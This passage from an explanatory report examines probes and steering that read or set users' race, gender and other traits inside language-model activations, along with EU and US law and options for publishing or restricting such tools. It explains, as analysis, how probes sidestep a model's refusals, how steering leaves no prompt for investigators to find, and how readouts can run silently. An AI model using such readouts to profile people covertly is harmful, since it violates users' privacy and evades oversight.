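Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use a person's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions that set the ban's scope. Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A biometric categorisation system assigns people to categories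 based on such data.

The ban therefore applies to software that guesses a shopper's religion from a camera image, but not to a chatbot that infers it from the words of a message. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission treated software that infers emotions from written text as non-biometric, even though writing style could be seen as a behavioural characteristic. It did count software that infers emotions from the way a person types as biometric. On that view, nearly all the language-model probes in earlier sections are outside the ban, however sensitive the trait.

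The list of traits also has gaps, as the table shows. The last column covers US federal hiring law, which regulates how employers treat people but does not ban inferring their traits.

| Trait | GDPR special category | AI Act biometric ban | US federal hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | Yes | No |
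| Health | Yes | No | Disability |
| Gender | No | No | Yes |
| Age | No | No | From 40 |

Inferring gender, age or health from a face can still make a system high-risk, and the GDPR also applies. The definition also leaves out categorisation that is a strictly necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that detects facial features to let shoppers preview a product on themselves. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, so a developer can label photographs by race to check that a face recognition system works equally well for everyone.

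Overlearning makes it harder to tell when this ban applies. The ban should not apply to someone who uses a network like Song and Shmatikov's only to predict gender, because they aren't inferring race, even though the network's representations reveal it. It should apply to a shop that adds a race probe and runs it on customers' faces. The case of an auditor who runs the same probe on live customers to look for discrimination is less clear, because the exception covers data sets and doesn't mention live analysis.

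Other EU bans concern how an inference is used. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data. That ban is not limited to biometric data, so it would cover a platform that inferred a user's religion from a chatbot's activations and used it to choose advertisements.

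### Neutralising race or gender in a hiring model

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, recognises two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately excludes one group, when the employer can't show that the job requires it. Even a justified practice is illegal if the employer refuses an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

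The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many Black workers, and the company could not show that either predicted job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

A hiring model can lead to claims of both disparate impact and disparate treatment. If it rejects graduates of certain colleges and thereby excludes many Black applicants, they could allege disparate impact. If it interviews the same candidate more often under a Black name than under a White one, as several models did, a White applicant could allege disparate treatment. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring such a claim. But disparate treatment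 generally requires intent, and it is unsettled whose intent counts when an employer doesn't know that its software infers race. An employer that learns of the gap from an audit and does nothing is easier to accuse, so a cautious company has a reason not to run one.

The federal government has stopped pursuing most disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing the rule, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 law still stands because only Congress can repeal it, so applicants can still sue. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue disparate-impact claims against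 a maker of screening software in *Mobley v. Workday*. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Under California regulations from 2025, evidence that an employer tested for bias can count in its defence.

This shift changes the risks of editing a model's internals. An employer had a strong reason to reduce gaps between groups when disparate impact was the larger threat, but it may now worry more that doing so will look like disparate treatment.

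The legal argument against the edit starts with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that edits a model because it dislikes the racial pattern of the model's decisions could face the same accusation.

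Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Congress added this rule in 1991 to stop employers from grading each racial group on its own scale. The edit by Karvonen and Marks superficially resembles that practice. In the two-number model, it moves the average Howard or Morehouse résumé down by about 2.36 along the race direction and the average Georgetown or Emory résumé up by the same amount. A plaintiff could argue that this is an adjustment whose size and sign depend on race.

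The defence would reply that the edit makes race irrelevant, much as an employer does by removing names from résumés. Every résumé goes through the same formula, and nobody needs to know which group an applicant belongs to. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court tested for discrimination by asking whether the employer's decision would change if the person's sex were different. By that test, the unedited model discriminates if changing the name changes its answer, and an edit that removes the difference corrects the discrimination.

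Part of the *Ricci* opinion supports this argument. The Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to act after it had seen who passed. Editing a model before anyone applies is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. It is still an open question whether a screening model is an "employment test", and whether changing its activations alters the results or only the test.

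These arguments apply more strongly to some edits than to others. The safest edit is probably one that an employer installs in advance because of evidence that names or pronouns were changing decisions. Adjusting the edit until men and women have equal hiring rates is riskier, because the employer is choosing a result by sex. Oracle LEACE shifts each applicant's representation according to that applicant's own label, so it looks much more like grading groups on separate scales. Setting a different decision threshold for each group is the clearest violation, because the statute explicitly prohibits different cut-off scores.

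Disparate-impact law may help applicants who want an employer to use an edit. The edit by Karvonen and Marks barely lowered most models' scores on a knowledge test, so an applicant could present it as the less harmful alternative that the employer refused. But the applicant would have to show that hiring decisions stayed equally good, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

EU equality law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and employers can justify only indirect discrimination on ordinary business grounds. The Court of Justice has limited automatic preferences for women, starting with *Kalanke* in 1995. An edit that only makes gender irrelevant gives nobody a preference, so a challenge on this ground is less likely to succeed, though the court has not considered one.

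Data protection law may be the greater obstacle in Europe. To neutralise race, the software has to calculate for each applicant the same number that a race probe would read. The GDPR sets no minimum duration for processing, so even a calculation that lasts a fraction of a second could count as processing data that reveal ethnic origin. Article 4a could authorise this as bias correction if the employer meets its conditions, and deleting the number immediately would satisfy one of them. Neutralising gender avoids the problem because Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't cover gender.

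## How much risk the tools add, and who should hold them

Internal readouts arguably add little risk, because whoever holds a model's activations usually also holds the text that produced them, and anyone with the text can ask a language model to guess the writer's traits. If both premises are true, a published probe gives someone who wants to misuse it almost nothing new. A profile built from someone's messages may still do great harm, but restricting probes won't prevent that harm if the text alone is enough to build the profile.

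### Vectors without the text

A chatbot's provider, or anyone who hosts an open-weight model, can already read the text the model processes, but people who handle stored embeddings may not have permission to read the original documents. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed short texts from embeddings and see their results as a reason to control access to stored embeddings.

Hospitals may even share embeddings of medical images deliberately, because they take less storage and computing than the images themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment that the recipients have no permission to learn about. The attacker could be another hospital in the project, which trains a probe on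 its own patients' records and applies it to everyone else's.

To measure what the embeddings add, He and colleagues first calculate how well the diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube. The best possible AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\beta|, \qquad \beta = P(\text{collapsed lung} \mid \text{tube}) - P(\text{collapsed lung} \mid \text{no tube})$$

If 70% of patients with a tube and 10% of those without one have a collapsed lung, β is 0.6 and the diagnosis alone scores 0.8 at predicting the tube. A probe that scores 0.75 on the embeddings might still tell which of two patients with the same diagnosis has a tube, which the diagnosis alone cannot do, so its lower score doesn't show that it is harmless. He and colleagues found this in practice. After they applied LEACE, an attack on the embeddings did worse overall than the diagnosis alone, but chest tubes remained detectable among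 patients with the same diagnosis.

In this example, the danger comes from sharing the vectors, since the attacker has labelled patient data and can train its own probe. A published probe would help someone who has vectors from a widely used model but no labelled examples.

### Asking a model to guess

Language models have been able to infer traits from text for years. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, describes giving GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. The model identified the writer's gender 86% of the time and ethnicity 82% of the time, compared with 50% and 60% for a baseline that used only how common each group was. For sexual orientation it was right 67% of the time, far below the baseline's 93%.

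Dating profiles are an easy test because people describe themselves in them. Kimi K2.6 did much worse on the real chatbot conversations in PRISM. Probes also did poorly on those conversations, so the results give little reason to think that a probe reveals much more than a direct question does.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to infer traits such as gender or ethnicity from a speaker's voice. *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested this with 43 synthetic voices, two scenarios and three direct prompts, and GPT-4o refused every time. A probe bypasses such refusals because it reads a model's activations rather than its answers. However, GPT-4o's customers cannot access its activations, so a published probe would not help them. The host of an open-weight model has access to its activations, but could also give the text to a different model that does not refuse. Publishing probes therefore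 does little to weaken the protection that refusals give people against a service's ordinary customers.

A model's answers may also understate what it has inferred. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal for measuring how much models infer about authors, points out that prompting gives only a lower bound. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a decoder that accurately identified user attributes from activations and outperformed direct prompting across its test tasks. But a decoder gets training that the prompted model does not, so a fairer comparison would give the same training to a classifier that reads the text. Liu and colleagues made nearly this comparison with hospital records. Their most accurate probe identified a patient's recorded race about 35% of the time, compared with about 30% for a classifier that read the written summaries.

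### Cheap and silent readouts

Llama-2-Chat-13B, the chatbot behind TalkTuner, represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications, while the model needs about 13 billion to process a single token. A provider could therefore read several traits at every turn of every conversation with very little extra computation. Anthropic notes that answering one question with an Activation Oracle, by contrast, takes more computation than producing the activation.

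But a provider that holds the text can also use a simple text classifier. Garg's classifier, which counts words and characters and doesn't need a language model, did as well as the probes on the role-played conversations. Probes take much less computation than asking a large model about every user, but they don't have that advantage over older text classifiers.

A probe also adds nothing to the prompt or the reply, so neither the user nor an employee who reviews transcripts would notice it. The same is true of a text classifier that runs in the background. A provider that has the text could therefore already infer a trait secretly and with little compute.

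### Setting an attribute

The argument that the tools add little is weakest for steering, because a text classifier can detect an attribute but can't change how the model responds to it. The nearest alternative to steering is a hidden instruction, such as one telling a chatbot to treat a customer as poor. The model might refuse the instruction or mention it to the customer, and an investigator could find it in the company's prompts. Steering edits the model's activations instead, so there is no written instruction for the model to refuse or reveal, or for an investigator to find. However, the evidence that such edits work comes from researchers' experiments, not from companies' treatment of real customers.

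Publishers can't easily release a tool that removes an attribute without also releasing one that sets it. Linear methods use the same direction for both. With Simai and colleagues' method, a cautious publisher could release the encoder that erases gender and withhold the decoder that can change it. But training produces both parts, so anyone who follows the published method also gets the decoder.

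### Publish the tools so that outsiders can audit

A company that wants to misuse a readout can build one, because it has the model, the conversations and the engineers. Chen and colleagues needed only a few thousand labelled conversations per attribute to train their probes. Outside auditors usually have far fewer resources, so keeping the tools secret would weaken them more than the companies they audit.

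Auditors may also need internal tools to notice a problem. An auditor who could see only a model's outputs would have missed the differences in expertise scores that Fuentes and Mueller found inside models.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders. They still conclude that dual use calls for responsible deployment and evaluation, but does not justify restricting research, because openness lets independent researchers check results and find hidden failures. But they ask researchers to work with developers to fix failures in a deployed model before publishing detailed analyses.

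Transluce, the lab behind the revealed-belief experiments, appears to hold a similar view. Its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a non-profit that builds a "public tech stack" for understanding and overseeing AI. One proposal at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was to create policy incentives for companies to open their models (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*).

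### Restrict access to the tools

A landlord or a small shop couldn't build a readout but might use one that somebody else had packaged. Restrictions can stop them, even if they can't stop a large AI company. The case for publishing rests on the assumption that the main threat is a company that could build its own readout.

Microsoft applied similar reasoning to face analysis. In June 2022, the company announced that it would retire features that inferred emotions and attributes such as gender and age from faces (Fortune, 2022). Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that offering predictions of sensitive attributes to customers "opens up a wide range of ways they can be misused". Microsoft also introduced "Limited Access", which adds scrutiny to how customers use its facial recognition.

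Microsoft's withdrawal of its service is only an analogy to internal readouts. Any customer could use that finished service, whereas readers of a research paper about probes still need a model, data and the skill to combine them. The analogy is closer for a trained probe that comes with simple software and works on a popular open model.

A narrower restriction applies to the data. The principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each person only the access their task requires. Work by He and colleagues applies this principle to shared embeddings, which should let recipients make the authorised diagnosis and as few other inferences as possible. Under this approach, a researcher could publish a probe while the hospital restricted access to the embeddings.

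### Avoid labelling people

Some critics object to inferring gender at all, whoever does it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, summarises the objection. Software that infers gender is often built on the assumption that gender is binary, fixed and biologically determined, which is scientifically inaccurate. Once someone labels a person's gender in a data set, later systems treat the label as fact. The paper also cites interviews in which transgender people described serious harms from automatic gender recognition.

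On this view, better accuracy would not solve the problem. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) cites research showing that systems that infer gender perform worse on transgender people and can't recognise non-binary people. A probe with two labels can't recognise non-binary people either, because it must place every user in one of two groups. Misgendering someone can be harmful even if no decision is based on it.

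This criticism developed mainly from work on faces, and a readout of a chatbot differs in one respect. When TalkTuner displays "male", it shows the chatbot's assumption about the user, which the user may reject. An auditor needs to know about that assumption because it may be wrong. But once a company stores "male" in a customer's profile, the assumption is treated as a fact about the customer.

Refusing to label people at all would also prevent auditors from comparing groups. Auditors can avoid guessing by asking people to volunteer their own labels, with as many options as they need. But this produces smaller samples, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

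### Show users what the model infers

A user usually knows better than any auditor whether a chatbot has misjudged them. Before building TalkTuner, Viégas and Wattenberg argued in *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) that sophisticated AI systems should have dashboards, as other complicated devices do, and that the model of the user was among the most important things to display. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which traces how a model gets from a user's weightlifting to the word "Male", cites the view that there is an ethical need to show people these inferences.

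The law professor Jonathan Zittrain made a similar proposal in *The Atlantic* in 2025. According to Weaver, Zittrain suggested that people could ask or demand that operators share their models' assumptions about them and allow corrections. One of Zittrain's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. The customer can't object to the estimate without knowing about it. The Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes Zittrain's further suggestion that people could insist that a model "'believe' something different" about them. A dashboard with working controls would make this possible.

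Some chatbots already let users read and delete stored memories. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish these memories from inferences. If Alice asks for help with a sick note, a memory might record the request, while the model might infer that she has a continuing illness. Deleting the memory doesn't reveal the inference or prevent the model from making it again. Some of their participants wanted to stop models from making certain inferences, not just to correct them or limit who could use them.

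Participants in the Berkman Klein workshop had several worries about this approach. Some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and malicious people could misuse dashboards. A dashboard also requires the provider to calculate traits for every user who opens it, including traits the provider might otherwise never have read. A user who corrects a wrong guess about their religion also reveals their actual religion to the company.

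### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over whether to publish or restrict the tools depends on how much activations reveal beyond the text itself. Researchers could test this by training the same classifier on real conversations twice, once with the text alone and once with the activations as well. An accuracy gain of one percentage point would support publishing the tools, while a gain of 20 points would be a strong reason to restrict them.

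The two sides also disagree about who would use published tools. Restrictions could prevent harm if many misusers depend on ready-made software, but they mainly hurt auditors if most misusers can build their own. Auditors who use a tool are easier to count than misusers, because secret readouts leave no public record.

The case for dashboards depends on readouts matching what the model uses. Otherwise a user could correct the display and still get the same biased answers. The Transluce experiments show that this can happen. Edits through one decoder changed its readout much more than they changed the model's replies.

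Better measurements would not settle the dispute over labelling. Someone who thinks it is wrong to assign people a gender without asking them may still think so even if the software is right 99% of the time.

### What each control costs

An organisation can keep a readout and limit what people do with it. The least intrusive option is to report only group averages. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the perceived gender and ethnicity of people in a huge collection of web images, but analyses gender only for whole groups because individual labels can misgender people. But an organisation can't use a group average to explain what happened to a particular applicant who complains.

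Averages can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a probe's average probability of "female" is 0.50 for 20 applicants, and 0.52 after one more person applies. The total has gone from 10 to 10.92, so the new applicant's probability is 0.92. Reporting only on large groups, or adding small random errors to the figures, makes such inferences harder, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect.

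Deleting each readout immediately after use keeps it out of permanent records. Panda and colleagues warn that once a system outputs an inferred trait, other systems may log it and build profiles that users "cannot inspect, correct or opt out of". However, a shop could use a reading to set a price and then delete it, which would destroy the evidence. Deletion also achieves little if a company keeps the text or the activations, because it can run the probe again.

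Logging access means recording who ran a probe, on which data and why. This makes secret use riskier for employees, which matters because a probe leaves no trace in the conversation. But someone independent has to read the logs, and the logs must leave out the probe's readings or they become another store of sensitive data. Logs also can't stop misuse that management has approved.

A company can separate the team that audits a model from the team that builds products. The auditors hold the probes and the labelled data, and product engineers receive only the size of any gap. This slows repairs, because engineers may need to see individual cases. The separation also weakens when the company fixes a bias by editing activations. In the edit that Karvonen and Marks used, the difference between a representation before and after the edit is

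$$h - h' = (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

The difference between an unedited activation and its edited version is a multiple of *u*, the direction for race or gender. A product engineer who can see both versions can therefore recover the direction and use it to read or set the attribute. To prevent this, the company would also have to restrict access to the unedited activations.

Under tiered release, anyone can obtain the less dangerous parts of a project but must apply for the rest. Liu and colleagues published their code, but the hospital records are available only to approved users who accept a data use agreement. The team sent none of the records to outside AI services, as the data set's rules require. Such arrangements protect patients, but they delay research and exclude people without the right credentials.

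Tiered release is less effective for the probes themselves. A probe for one attribute of Llama-2-Chat-13B is a small file of about 5,000 numbers, so one approved user could easily pass it on. Withholding labelled data may not help much either, since others could make their own as Chen and colleagues did, by having language models play users.

Contracts can forbid recipients from inferring traits, identifying people or passing data on, but they are hard to enforce because the publisher has to discover a secret breach and then act on it. Broad terms can also deter honest auditors. A ban on "inferring ethnicity", for example, might cover both a shop that discriminates and a researcher trying to expose it.

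Organisations that share vectors can also erase an attribute first, but this can conflict with the purpose of sharing. In the chest X-ray example, suppose erasure gives patients with and without a tube the same average representation within each diagnosis, *m*₁ for a collapsed lung and *m*₀ for none. The overall averages for the two tube groups then differ by

$$(0.7\,m_1 + 0.3\,m_0) - (0.1\,m_1 + 0.9\,m_0) = 0.6\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

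This is zero only if *m*₁ equals *m*₀, in which case a standard linear probe can't learn the diagnosis. So if the hospital keeps the diagnosis readable to linear probes, it can't hide the tube from them both overall and within each diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary LEACE had lost, with similar leakage within diagnoses. Fitting it requires data labelled with both the diagnosis and the sensitive attribute.

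### Why provider controls do not reach open-weight models

A provider can enforce these controls only on computers it runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it with their own software, so they can leave out the logging and keep every activation. They can also retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. The original developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

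A licence still binds the people who accept it, and privacy and discrimination laws also apply to hosts. But these can be enforced only after someone discovers what the host has done. An employer that buys a service from a host could ask for the right to inspect the host's system, but a job applicant has no such bargaining power.

Open-weight models are also useful to auditors, who can edit the models' activations as Karvonen and Marks did. Closing the models would make providers' controls more effective, but outsiders would have to rely more on the providers' honesty.

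### What laboratories and publishers do

Researchers who release these tools tend to describe the risks without limiting access. In their ethics statement, for example, Simai and colleagues warn about steering but set no conditions on the decoder's use. Anthropic's summary of Activation Oracles covers their cost and reliability, but not their misuse or the terms of their release.

Some publication checklists ask about safeguards. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) answers "N/A", on the grounds that it releases analysis code rather than new models or scraped data, and that its probes are meant to reduce harm, not to support surveillance. Those probes detect safety problems, not personal traits. The checklist recommends usage rules or restricted access for releases with a high risk of misuse, but lets researchers decide whether their own work carries that risk. Researchers could use the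 same reasoning to answer "N/A" for a probe that detects ethnicity, since it generates no text and they may intend it for audits.

None of these publishers sets out a policy specifically for tools that read or set sensitive attributes in a model's representations. General usage policies may still apply. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, for example, forbids users from inferring health or demographic information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires. That wording covers inferences from activations as well as from text.
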